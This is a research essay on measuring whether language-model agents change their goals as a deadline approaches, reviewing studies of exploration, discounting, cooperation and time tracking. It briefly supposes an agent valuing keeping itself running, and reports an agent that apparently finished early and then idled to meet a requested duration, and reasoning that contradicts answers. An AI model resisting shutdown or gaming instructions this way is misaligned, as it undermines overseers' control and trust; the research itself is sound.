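The correctness and features of the earlier coding example can stand for any set of outcomes. Let x₁, x₂ and so on measure the outcomes that an agent might value, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the weights it gives them, scaled to add up to 1. If the agent's perceived horizon is h, the value of an action a is

V(a, h) = w₁(h) × E[x₁ | a, h] + w₂(h) × E[x₂ | a, h] + …

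where E[x₁ | a, h] is how much of the first outcome the agent expects if it takes action a with h left. The horizon can influence a choice through these expected outcomes or through the weights. To find the fixed-goal baseline, an experimenter keeps the weights that the agent showed at a long horizon and recalculates the expected outcomes for a short one. A goal shift is a change in the weights between the two horizons that remains when the expected outcomes are held fixed.

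In the slot-machine, prisoner's dilemma and late-payment examples, only the expected outcomes changed. The slot-machine agent's only goal was total payoff, whether it had one round left or six.

The earlier choice between a one-minute repair and a one-minute feature holds the expected outcomes fixed. The experimenter can then vary how much each option delivers and find the point at which the agent switches. Suppose that, with all day available, the agent needs at least two features to give up one unit of correctness. Its weights are two thirds on correctness and one third on features. If it needs only one feature when 20 minutes remain, both weights are one half, and the agent's goals have shifted.

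In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate weights of this kind from language models' choices in games about shared resources. The weighted outcomes are the agent's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between the two and an effect on the environment. They treat the number of remaining rounds as part of the situation rather than the preferences. Separate parameters capture how much the agent discounts later rewards, how often it looks only one step ahead, how reliably it picks the action with the highest value, whether it tends to repeat itself and how often it chooses at random.

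They fix the total of the weights because the overall strength of a preference is hard to distinguish from how reliably the agent chooses. In a test of perceived time, an agent that cared half as much about everything near the end would therefore look like one that had become more careless, and the definition above would not count the change as a goal shift.

Abels and colleagues assume that the weights are the same in games of one to five rounds. An experimenter could test for a goal shift by fitting separate weights to short and long games and checking whether the separate weights predict new choices better than one shared set.

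### What the baseline assumes about the agent

The expected outcomes in the formula are the agent's own expectations. Measuring its perceived horizon shows whether it is wrong about the time left, but it may also misjudge how long its work takes. Suppose the coding agent has 15 minutes left and its tests take 8, which leaves 7 minutes for a repair. It should run the tests if it believes a repair takes 5 minutes, but they are of little use if it believes a repair takes 10. Researchers who calculate the baseline from true durations could mistake a wrong estimate for a new priority.

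Experimenters can remove some of this uncertainty by stating the relevant facts, as Abels and colleagues did when they told each model the exact rule its partner would follow. They can also measure beliefs separately. In a simple grid world, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates an agent's beliefs from its internal activations and explicit reports, and infers its preferences from its behaviour. However, finding a belief in the activations does not establish that the agent acts on it.

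What an agent must give up to take an action matters as much as what it believes. Economists face a similar problem when people buy less of something after its price has risen and its reputation has suffered. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, studied tobacco in Britain. They show that a consumer who has lost some taste for tobacco behaves exactly like one whose tastes are unchanged but who faces a higher price. If the amount bought differs in every period, a changing taste for tobacco alone can explain any finite record of prices and purchases. They therefore look for the smallest change in taste that would explain the purchases, given the prices people paid.

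As a deadline approaches, the same action takes a larger share of an agent's remaining time. A five-minute test uses about 1% of an eight-hour limit but a quarter of a 20-minute one. An experimenter can record these shares and look for the smallest change in the weights on the agent's goals that would explain its choices. If no change is necessary, the choices are not evidence of a goal shift. This cautious rule will miss some real shifts, but it prevents the experimenter from reporting a new goal when the agent is only responding to having less time.

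An agent with unchanged goals may also act differently because a reward is nearer or further away. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe an agent that can buy a gym membership (−1), exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (+30). It divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. Before buying, it values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it buys. Once it has the membership, it values the rest of the plan at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. It abandons the plan as the effort comes closer, even though its values for the three events have not changed. An agent that discounts like this could also skip a laborious check when the time comes to do it, and an experimenter might wrongly attribute this to the deadline. Keeping the delay between choice and outcome the same in both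 conditions avoids the problem.

Estimating an agent's discount rate is less reliable than controlling it. Older work in economics, described in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), found that choices alone can't separate discounting from current payoffs without further restrictions. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) examined a common remedy, varying future payoffs while holding current ones fixed. This narrows the discount rate to a finite set of values, but not always to a single one.

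### Whether choices can reveal the weights

Even with complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour, an experimenter cannot infer its goals without assuming something about how it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An agent that submits untested code might want working code and plan badly, want broken code and plan well, or follow a habit that serves no goal. Preferring the simplest explanation does not determine which of these is true.

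Detecting a change in goals requires a weaker assumption than identifying the goals. If the planner, the beliefs and the available outcomes are the same at both horizons, a reliable difference in choices has to come from the goals, even if the planner is biased. But a deadline may well change the planner, since an agent in a hurry may think less before it acts. Experimenters can check for this by including choices in which one option is better in every respect. If the agent gets more of these wrong when time is short, its planning has deteriorated, which could also explain its other choices.

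Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give a more encouraging result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, for an agent that chooses near-optimally in a known way. Its behaviour in one environment fits many reward functions, but its behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward function up to a constant. Under some conditions, behaviour over a finite horizon is also enough, provided that the rewards do not change over time. A test for goal shift can't rely on this finite-horizon result, because whether the rewards change is what it is testing. The environments therefore have to vary within each horizon. For the coding agent, this means varying how many features the agent must give up to make a repair, first with eight hours left and then with 20 minutes left, and estimating the weights separately each time.

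Estimated weights should also have to predict choices the experimenter left out of the estimation, because weights that fit the observed choices can still generalise poorly. In a small example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), about 40% of the reward functions that reproduced the behaviour of two agents generalised poorly to new tasks.

An experimenter can also test the whole method on an agent whose goals are known. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* trained an open model to have one of two levels of risk aversion, then accurately recovered both levels from the model's choices on new menus. An experimenter could similarly train an agent to place fixed weights on correctness and features. If the method then shows a goal shift between long and short episodes, either the baseline is wrong or the training did not hold under time pressure.

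Instructing a model to have certain goals is easier than training it to have them, but less reliable. Abels and colleagues told models to care only about the environment. With this same instruction, the models' estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.985 in one game and 0.423 in another. Because changing the game alone can produce a gap that large, the long and short episodes should use the same task.

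## Choosing measures that reveal priorities

Estimating how much weight an agent gives to different outcomes requires choices in which it must give up some of one outcome to get more of another. Researchers have given language models many such choices, mostly borrowed from psychology and economics, including whether to explore, wait for a larger reward or cooperate.

### Exploration

Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the Horizon Task in 2014 to study how people explore. A participant plays many games, each with two new slot machines. Each machine pays points that vary around its own average, which the participant doesn't know. In *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, the payments have a standard deviation of 8 points, so a single play is a poor guide to a machine's average. The experimenter dictates the first four plays of each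 game, and the participant then chooses freely, once in short games and six times in long ones.

The dictated plays control what the participant knows. In unequal games they include one play of one machine and three of the other, and in equal games two plays of each. Suppose machine A pays 50 on its only play in an unequal game, while machine B averages 50 over three. The machines look equally good, but the participant would learn more from another play of A. Now suppose A averages 44 and B averages 52 in an equal game. The participant would learn about the same amount from another play of either, so gaining information is not a reason to choose A.

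*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* uses this difference to define two kinds of exploration. Directed exploration is how much more often people pick the less familiar machine in long unequal games than in short ones. Random exploration is how much more often they pick the machine with the lower average in long equal games than in short ones. For example, someone who picks the less familiar machine in 40% of short unequal games and 60% of long ones shows 20 percentage points of directed exploration. Researchers mainly analyse the first free choice, because participants no longer have the same information after it.

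Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, pooled data from 1,392 participants and found that people explored more in both ways when games were long. Neural networks trained to predict the first free choice were right 81% of the time in short games and 73% in long ones. Choices in long games became easier to predict as the end approached. An agent that reacted like these people would choose more consistently near a deadline, which an experimenter could mistake for stronger preferences.

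*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) presents the task to language models as text. A line such as "There are 5 trials in this game" gives the game's length, so the experimenter can change that number and leave the rest of the prompt alone. But a model can easily overlook a single line, so in some episodes the experimenter should ask the model how many choices remain.

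The total score on this task is a poor measure of exploration. The machine that looks better after four plays usually is better, so a model can score well by choosing it every time. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tried the task on GPT-3 in 2023, and Coda-Forno and colleagues included it in their 2024 tests of 35 models. Of the seven well-known models compared in detail in the 2024 tests, six scored higher than people, but only one of the seven, LLaMA-2-70-chat, showed more random exploration than people did. These early results are now mostly of historical interest.

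The later paper *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning before a choice greatly increased models' directed exploration in ten-round games with two machines. Models that answered immediately showed less of it than people, while OpenAI's o3-mini showed more than people at its high reasoning setting. In a harder game with four machines whose averages drifted over 300 rounds, extra reasoning did not produce effective directed exploration. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of rounds fixed in each game, so their results do not show how models respond to a shorter horizon. But the results suggest that if a deadline makes an agent reason less, its directed exploration may fall even though its goals are the same. To address this confound, an experimenter should record how many tokens the agent spends on reasoning,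 or set the same reasoning budget in both conditions.

Some newer models still explore weakly, which can have little to do with their priorities. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 two options that gave rewards equally often. The models almost always began with the one labelled X. At the least random output settings, they switched after an unrewarded choice only 3% to 9% of the time. If an experimenter always labelled the familiar option X, this behaviour would look like a preference for the familiar, so the labels and positions should alternate.

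The same study shows that random exploration depends partly on settings the experimenter chooses, such as sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. When one option was clearly better, Gemini 2.5 chose it 98% of the time with the strictest settings and 65% with the loosest. The settings therefore have to be identical at both horizons.

An agent may also explore little because it is bad at exploring. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) separates what an agent loses through ignorance from what it gives up to learn. In one illustration, the best possible score is 15, but an agent that knows only part of the environment can score at most 9, so it loses 6 points through ignorance. It then tries an unfamiliar route and scores only 3, but what it learns would let it score 12. Its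 loss through ignorance has fallen to 3 points, although its score has dropped. Researchers can calculate this only in an environment whose best solution they already know.

Grams and colleagues told their agents to gather information, but most still struggled to explore. An agent like that would explore little no matter how much time it had left. Before testing how a deadline affects exploration, an experimenter should confirm that the agent explores when it has plenty of time and something to gain.

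The tasks in *Failing to Explore* (2026) could extend such a test beyond slot machines. In one, a model uses a fixed number of queries to search for the highest point of a hidden function. The tasks include mediocre solutions that are easy to find early and can lead the model to stop looking. An experimenter could tell the model it has 10 queries in some episodes and 50 in others, then compare the first five queries, when neither budget has run out.

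All these tasks have a single goal, such as points, so an agent may explore less in a shorter game without changing its goals. A better design places identical games, each lasting a few seconds, inside a longer session and tells the agent that either 20 minutes or eight hours remain in the session. If each game allows only one choice and the agent knows that the machines will change, nothing it learns about a machine can raise its later score. Suppose it picks the less familiar machine 45% of the time with eight hours left and 30% with 20 minutes left. The information is equally useful in both cases, so the drop would suggest that the agent values learning for its own sake less when less time remains. It could also mean that the agent has become more cautious, since the less familiar machine is the riskier bet. Adding games in which the agent knows the odds of both options would help distinguish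 these explanations.

### Sooner and later rewards

Someone who prefers $50 today to $100 in a year is discounting the later reward. A common formula for this is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay in days, V is what the delayed amount is worth now and k is the discount rate. The formula is called hyperbolic, and the gym example in the previous section used it with k = 1 per step. A higher k means less patience. With k = 0.013 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth 100/2.3, or about $43 today. With k = 0.005, it is worth 100/1.5, or about $67. Offered $55 today instead, someone with the higher rate would take it and someone with the lower rate would wait.

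These rates are of little use for studying deadlines measured in minutes. If an agent receives $100 at the end of an eight-hour session, D is a third of a day, so the reward is worth $99.57 at the higher rate and $99.83 at the lower one. Two agents that make very different choices over months should therefore behave almost identically over an afternoon, unless they discount by steps or tokens instead of days.

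Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave language models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between smaller immediate payments and larger delayed ones. Human participants in earlier research had an average discount rate of about 0.013, where a lower rate means more patience. Two small Qwen models had rates of 0.0025 and 0.0016, and a Gemini and a Claude model both had rates of 0.0016. By this measure, the models are several times more patient than people.

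In a second method, the researchers varied the later amount in each question to find where the model switched from "now" to "later". The median rate for Qwen3-4B rose to 0.018 and the mean to 0.076, so the model now looked less patient than people. When it wrote out its reasoning first, they found a switching point for only 10 of the 27 questions. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. Setting 31 = 620/(1 + 7k) gives k = 19/7, so this choice implies a rate above about 2.7 per day, more than a thousand times the rate from the questionnaire.

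When two methods disagree this much, neither gives a stable baseline for measuring a deadline's effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) suggests that the problem is common. A consistent chooser should be more willing to wait when the later reward is larger or the delay is shorter. The fitted choices of most models tested, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. An experimenter should check for the pattern in episodes without a deadline and drop the measure for any model that doesn't show it.

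The investment test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues offers a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Its 960 prompts provide useful checks by varying the stated horizon, the size of the later payment, the order and labels of the options, and the description of the situation. When only the six-month payment could arrive in time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 split its choices evenly between the two payments because it was choosing whichever option came first. When the options swapped places, it chose the same payment in at most 6% of cases. Without that check, the even split could have looked like indecision.

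The order of the options also mattered for some larger models. When the prompt stated no horizon, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 94% of the time if it was listed second and 17% if it was listed first. The 55% average therefore mostly reflects position, not a mild preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later payment more than 90% of the time in either order, which is much better evidence of a default preference.

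Perfect answers can also come from a shallow rule. Some Claude models always correctly rejected the ten-year payment when the horizon was one to five years. According to the researchers, these models simply favoured the earlier payment for any horizon under ten years, a rule that failed at longer horizons. Testing only one short and one long horizon would probably not have exposed this rule.

The investment test only measures reasoning about means. To test goals, both rewards have to arrive before the agent's time runs out. For example, the coding agent could choose between one bug fix now and two fixes in five minutes, with delivery of either guaranteed. If it waits when eight hours remain but takes the single fix when 20 minutes remain, it has become less patient even though both options were still available. This choice also changes the agent's environment, whereas the model will never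 receive the $20,000.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach by instructing 12 models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and asking them to choose between small payments at different times. From the answers they calculated a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it is delayed. A model that treats 20 cents in four weeks as worth 19 cents now has a discount factor of 0.95 over that period.

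Their measure, the Manipulability of Time Orientation, is the average factor under the future-oriented instruction minus the average under the present-oriented one. The largest possible difference was 0.95 − 0.62 = 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close. Grok-3 gave identical answers in all trials, and GPT-4o discounted later rewards more when told to be future-oriented.

A high score on this measure mainly shows that a model can follow an instruction, because the instruction specifies the kind of answer to give. That is different from becoming less patient after learning that 20 minutes remain. The measure is still useful for checking the questions. If even a direct instruction to favour the present does not change a model's answers, an experimenter cannot conclude much if a deadline has no effect either.

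Mazyaki and colleagues also told models to imagine living through a national disaster, with scarce resources and an uncertain future. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini then tended to favour immediate rewards. This scenario comes closer to changing perceived remaining time, but the same prompt told the models to forget that they were AI and act as humans, so the models may have been portraying how a person in a disaster would choose.

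With an open model, an experimenter can change the preference without using words. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed vector to the internal activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 while it was answering. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4, and subtracting the vector moved answers towards the short term. Stronger steering degraded the model's text. Steering also allows the reverse of the earlier check on an agent trained to have fixed weights. The experimenter can steer an agent towards the short term in half the episodes. If the measure shows no difference between the halves, it would probably also miss a shift caused by a deadline.

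Results on discounting and exploration may not be independent. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports a link between the two in people. An agent that became less patient might therefore also explore less, and an experimenter should not count these changes as two separate shifts.

### Cooperation in repeated games

In their prisoner's dilemma tournaments, Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models the chance that each round would be the last and instructed them to maximise their total score. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini cooperated, alongside what a selfish agent should do against Grim Trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects in every later round.

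| Chance that each round is the last | Selfish agent against Grim Trigger | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cooperates | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | Cooperates | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | Defects | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's drop from 77% to 2% is the largest response to a shorter horizon in any of these studies, but it matches the selfish agent's switch, so it does not suggest a goal shift.

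GPT-4o mini's rise in cooperation is harder to explain by self-interest. The model may have cared more about its partner when the end was near, which would resemble the human preference for close relationships. A more mundane explanation is that it usually opened by cooperating and defected mainly in reply to defections. With a 75% chance of ending, games last about 1.3 rounds on average, so three quarters of all moves are opening moves, compared with about one in ten when the chance is 10%. A player with this fixed habit would appear more cooperative in shorter games even if it didn't respond to the horizon.

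There is also little data. The researchers ran each of these tournaments once, with five phases in which successful strategies multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini disappeared after the second phase, so its 96% comes from roughly 120 moves. By the fourth phase, 17 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini, and the other seven used a strategy that always opens with defection. The models in different tournaments therefore faced different opponents.

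Comparing only the opening moves, against one fixed opponent and over many repetitions, would remove most of these problems. Cooperation would still depend on trust as well as concern, so an agent may defect either because it values its partner's score less or because it expects the partner to defect.

A researcher can ask the agent to divide ten points between itself and a partner who has no say. The agent's choice then doesn't depend on trust, and if the two will never meet again, it doesn't depend on reputation either. If the agent gives away four points when eight hours of the session remain but two when 20 minutes remain, it would have changed how it weighs the partner's payoff against its own. However, an agent may care about points only because the prompt tells it to, so it would be better to divide something with a visible use, such as computing time for two users' jobs.

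### What could stand for emotionally meaningful goals

Socioemotional selectivity theory predicts that people who see their remaining time as limited explore less and turn to emotionally meaningful goals. Reduced exploration has fairly direct counterparts in agents, but the turn to emotionally meaningful goals does not, because an agent's behaviour does not establish whether anything has emotional meaning for it.

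Finishing assigned work, the user's welfare, familiar partners and notes for a successor are possible substitutes, but none is an established equivalent. For each, the table gives a possible choice between two options that each take one minute and can be finished before the deadline. The last column gives a reason the agent might favour the candidate goal more near the end even if its goals haven't changed.

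| Candidate goal | A choice that tests it | Why it could rise with unchanged goals |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing assigned work | Close the reported bug, or look into an odd pattern elsewhere in the code | What the agent learns from the pattern may only be useful later |
| The user's welfare | Warn the user that backups have stopped, or add a requested feature | The agent may have no later chance to give the warning |
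| Familiar partners | Ask for a review from an agent it has worked with, or from a new one | Finding out whether the new one is reliable is less useful |
| Notes for a successor | Write a handoff note, or add a requested feature | Someone else may now have to continue the work |

Finishing assigned work is the easiest of these to measure, but it is also what the operator asked for. People who turn to family near the end of life are usually following their own wishes, whereas an agent that concentrates on its assignment may be following instructions more strictly. A rise in this measure could therefore reflect either stricter rule-following or a change in goals. The experimenter can reduce this problem by stating in the prompt that the operator considers both options equally good uses of the next minute.

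The user's welfare is closer in content to what people find meaningful because it involves concern for a particular person. The main difficulty is that an agent may always put it first. If the agent already sends the backup warning in every eight-hour episode, a deadline cannot make it send the warning more often. The experimenter should therefore vary how serious the problem is, from a failed backup to a misspelled name on an invoice, and find the point at which the agent works on the feature instead.

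A choice between familiar and unfamiliar partners most closely matches the human experiments, which offered a family member or a recent acquaintance. An experimenter can create familiarity by having the agent complete several tasks with one partner before the choice. But that familiarity may consist of a few pages of text in the agent's context window, whereas closeness between people involves years of shared history. The choice also overlaps with exploration. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) places research on trust and delegation next to research on exploration, because an agent has to decide whom to rely on when it is uncertain about others' abilities. With little time left, even an agent whose only goal is good reviews should stick with the partner it knows.

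The choice is more informative if the agent has no reason to wonder how good the newcomer is. The experimenter could state in the prompt that each partner found 95 of the last 100 planted bugs and that the agent will not work with either of them again. The agent then has nothing useful to learn about the newcomer. If it still chooses the familiar partner more often as the deadline approaches, rising from 55% of the time with eight hours left to 75% with 20 minutes left, having less time to benefit from learning about a newcomer would not explain the increase. The experimenter should also swap the partners' names and their order in the prompt.

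Notes for a successor are a natural measure for agents, but they fit the human theory less well because, unlike dinner with an old friend, a handoff note has value only in the future and only for someone else. If an agent wrote more notes before a shutdown, its priorities might have changed in a way the theory doesn't predict. Or it might have wanted the work to continue all along and not needed a note until then.

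These candidates may also leave out what matters most to a particular agent. Some of its goals, such as keeping itself running, could fall outside all four rows, as the goals about identity in people's bucket lists do. The experimenter can check by offering a wide range of one-minute activities and estimating a weight for each, once with eight hours left and again with 20 minutes left. With 20 activities and the usual 5% threshold for significance, about one weight would appear to change by chance, so the experimenter has to confirm any change in new episodes.

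The report of such a test should name the outcome it measured. If the agent's choices gave more weight to the user's welfare, the report should say so. Describing this as a turn to what is emotionally meaningful would assume that the two are equivalent, which nobody has demonstrated.

### Actions and self-reports

Asking an agent about its priorities takes much less work than estimating them from its choices, but its answers may not match what it does. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared reasoning models' written reasoning with their choices. References to exploration appeared in 92% of the written reasoning. A separate model rated how strongly each piece of reasoning expressed an intention to explore. These ratings did not correlate with how rare or novel the reasoning models' subsequent choices were, and correlated only weakly with how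 much new ground those choices covered.

The models may have been reporting their aims accurately. When the researchers gave a model a tool that estimated uncertainty, all three correlations became positive. That model may have been trying to explore before it had the tool, but couldn't tell which options would be informative. An experimenter who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated how much these models explored, but might have underestimated how much they were trying to explore by looking only at their choices.

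A model's reasoning sometimes contradicts the answer that directly follows it. In one test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B chose between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days. When the larger sum was $924, it wrote that it preferred the $47 and answered "now". At $925, it gave nearly the same argument for taking the money today but answered "later".

Payne and Alloui-Cros put more trust in explanations. They collected almost 32,000 from their tournaments and found that the models often discussed how long the game might last. In one case, Gemini defected and mentioned the 25% chance that the game would end. They argue that such reasoning influenced the moves. Gemini played very differently when the chance was 75%, which suggests that it used the stated chance, but this evidence comes from its moves. A model could also mention the horizon when explaining a move it would have made anyway.

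Measurements inside a model don't settle the matter either. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) found that seven open models represent stated horizons, from one day to 500 years, on a roughly logarithmic scale, so the step from one day to ten is about as large as the step from ten days to a hundred. But they also report that the components that represent the horizon most strongly are mostly not the ones that use it.

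Choices are better evidence of an agent's priorities than statements about what it would do, provided that the agent chooses the same option when their order changes and that the choice has real effects in its environment. An agent that spends one of its last 20 minutes writing a handoff note gives up something else it could have done in that minute, while an agent that only says it would write one doesn't have to give up anything.

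Self-reports are more useful for finding out what an agent believes, which the experimenter must know to calculate the fixed-goal baseline. Suppose the coding agent repairs the fault when it has all day and adds the feature when it has 20 minutes. In separate episodes, the experimenter stops the agent just before the choice and asks how much time is left, how long each job will take and what the user wants most. If the agent answers that a user in such a hurry must need the feature for a demonstration, its choice may reflect a new belief about the user rather than new goals. The experimenter can test this by stating in the prompt that no demonstration is planned and that the user values both jobs equally, then checking whether the agent goes back to the repair.

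## Making the agent register how much time is left

An agent told that it has 20 minutes left may not act as if it does. It has to notice the limit, keep track of time as it works and judge how much work still fits. If it fails at any of these, an experimenter may conclude that having little time left doesn't change the agent's priorities, when the agent never believed it was short of time.

Agents can be shown the time and still make little use of it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) used 1,864 conversations in which a user returns, after varying lengths of time, to something the agent has already looked up or done. Human raters judged whether the agent should check again or answer from what it had. On a score where 50% is chance, the best of 18 models reached just above 55% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with them. Timestamps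 made most models check more often, both when the raters wanted a check and when they did not, so the models responded to the timestamps but much less than they should have to the amount of time that had passed.

Telling the models the elapsed time, so they didn't have to calculate it, helped little. A general reminder to be aware of the time had almost no effect. The models also checked more often as conversations got longer, with or without timestamps, which suggests that they treated the number of turns as a sign of how much time had passed. An experimenter should therefore keep the number of turns before a choice the same at both horizons. These models are old, but their failures are still a good reason to test a format before relying on it.

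### A negotiation against the clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal and colleagues had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and one as the candidate. They had to settle seven issues, such as salary, vacation and start date, and each had a private table showing how many points each option was worth to it. Both could gain by trading, because vacation was worth more to the candidate and the start date was worth more to the manager. Either could accept the latest offer, make a new one, or walk away to an outside offer worth 4,500 points.

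Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate speech, the simulation deducted time for each message at a rate of 150 words a minute, so a 100-word message used up 40 seconds. The agents knew this rule and could in principle have estimated the remaining time by counting words. Control pairs learned the total time only at the start, while the others also saw a line such as "137 seconds left" before every message they received.

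With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, pairs reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) without the updates and in 97 of 300 (32%) with them. The rates without and with updates were 0% and 8% at 240 seconds, 1% and 33% at 300, and 11% and 56% at 360.

The updates hardly changed what the agents offered. In both conditions, first offers were worth about 20,000 points to the two sides combined, more than twice what their outside offers were worth. But for offers of equal value under the same deadline, the odds of acceptance were more than six times as high with the updates. The agents had the same instructions and payoffs in both conditions, so the 4% doesn't show a preference for holding out, though someone who assumed that all the agents knew how much time was left might have read it that way.

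When the limit was five to nine messages in total instead of an amount of time, 98% to 100% of pairs using the same model reached a deal. In the five negotiations that failed, one agent had deliberately taken its outside offer. So the model could negotiate well under a limit. This doesn't prove that tracking time was the whole problem, because long messages use up more time but count the same as short ones toward a message limit.

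Sehgal and colleagues replaced the remaining time with the words "Deadline approaching--act with urgency" to test whether the agents needed the number. Pairs reached even more deals with this message than with the countdown, so an agent can evidently behave as if time is short without knowing how much is left.

In May 2026, the researchers tested three models in two further conditions that kept the deadline at the start. One also repeated the original total at every turn, and the other instructed agents to work out the remaining time themselves before each move. Because the models' overall rates had drifted since the first experiment, the researchers ran each condition alongside new control and countdown groups, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

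| Addition to the starting deadline | Model | Deals without it | Deals with it | Deals with a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of the total time | GPT-4.1 | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| Reminder of the total time | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| Reminder of the total time | GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| Instruction to track time | GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
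| Instruction to track time | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| Instruction to track time | GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Reminders alone never did as well as the countdown, so the number of seconds left mattered too. The self-tracking results are harder to interpret because the instruction spelled out the arithmetic (count the words, divide by 2.5 and subtract from the total) and then told the agent to decide its strategy accordingly. The countdown condition lacked that last step, which may be why GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with self-tracking. The instruction made GPT-5-mini worse at closing deals. When the researchers stopped deducting time for speech, the model closed 21% to 60% of deals with the instruction, depending on the deadline, and at least 95% without it.

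Across the ten model configurations in the main experiment, only five of the differences between control and countdown were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some configurations had no room to show an effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off never reached a deal in either condition, and GPT-5 spent so long reasoning that its pairs exchanged an average of only 2.5 messages. GPT-5.1-chat-latest, negotiating without the speech charge, had the opposite problem at longer limits. The countdown raised its deal rate from 1% to 84% at 30 seconds, but from 120 seconds upwards every pair reached a deal with or without it. To compare formats, an experimenter needs a limit that is tight but achievable for the model being tested.

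### Agents that try to work for a set time

All of those models date from 2025. *AgentTime*, which Ofengenden and Andriushchenko published in October 2026, tested newer agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including coding, computer use, research and exam questions. Each agent did every task three times in fresh sessions, with instructions to work on it "for a full" 1.25, 5 or 20 minutes, for example. The three durations typically increased by a factor of four, and across all tasks they ranged from about a minute to 60 hours.

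| Agent and harness | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical factor by which runs missed | Within-task slope | Increase in runtime for a request 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 | 0.24 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77 | 0.58 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18 | 0.90 | 12.1 times |

The within-task slope measures how strongly runtime depends on the requested time when the task stays the same. A slope of 1 means runtime rises in proportion to the requested time, and a slope of 0 means the requested time makes no difference. For a slope of s, requesting 16 times as much time produces a run 16ˢ times as long. The slope has to be measured within tasks because longer requested times went with harder tasks, which take longer anyway. Pooling all the tasks raises Fable's slope from 0.24 to 0.59.

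The first comparison changed the model and the harness together, so the researchers also ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. Astra's slope was 0.71 higher than Fable's when both ran in Claude Code, and 0.69 higher when both ran in Codex. Changing the harness shifted each model's slope by only about 0.15, so the model explains most of the gap. The harness still matters in practice, because Astra's share of punctual runs fell by more than half in Claude Code, although some of that drop may be due to the swapped runs using a different provider.

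Runtime is only indirect evidence of how much time an agent thinks it has left. Fable may have known that 40 minutes remained and stopped because it considered the task finished. This explanation fits its slopes, which were 0.77 on open-ended work, where there is always more to improve, and 0.16 on everything else. Astra could also end on time without having worked the whole time. In 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep.

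Sometimes, though, an agent does lose track of its time limit. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes before checking the time to "pace this against the 1.25-minute window you asked for". It took 15 minutes to answer. The researchers report that Fable tended to count the requested time from its first look at the clock. In a test of goals, any choice it made before that look would be weak evidence of how it behaves with 75 seconds left.

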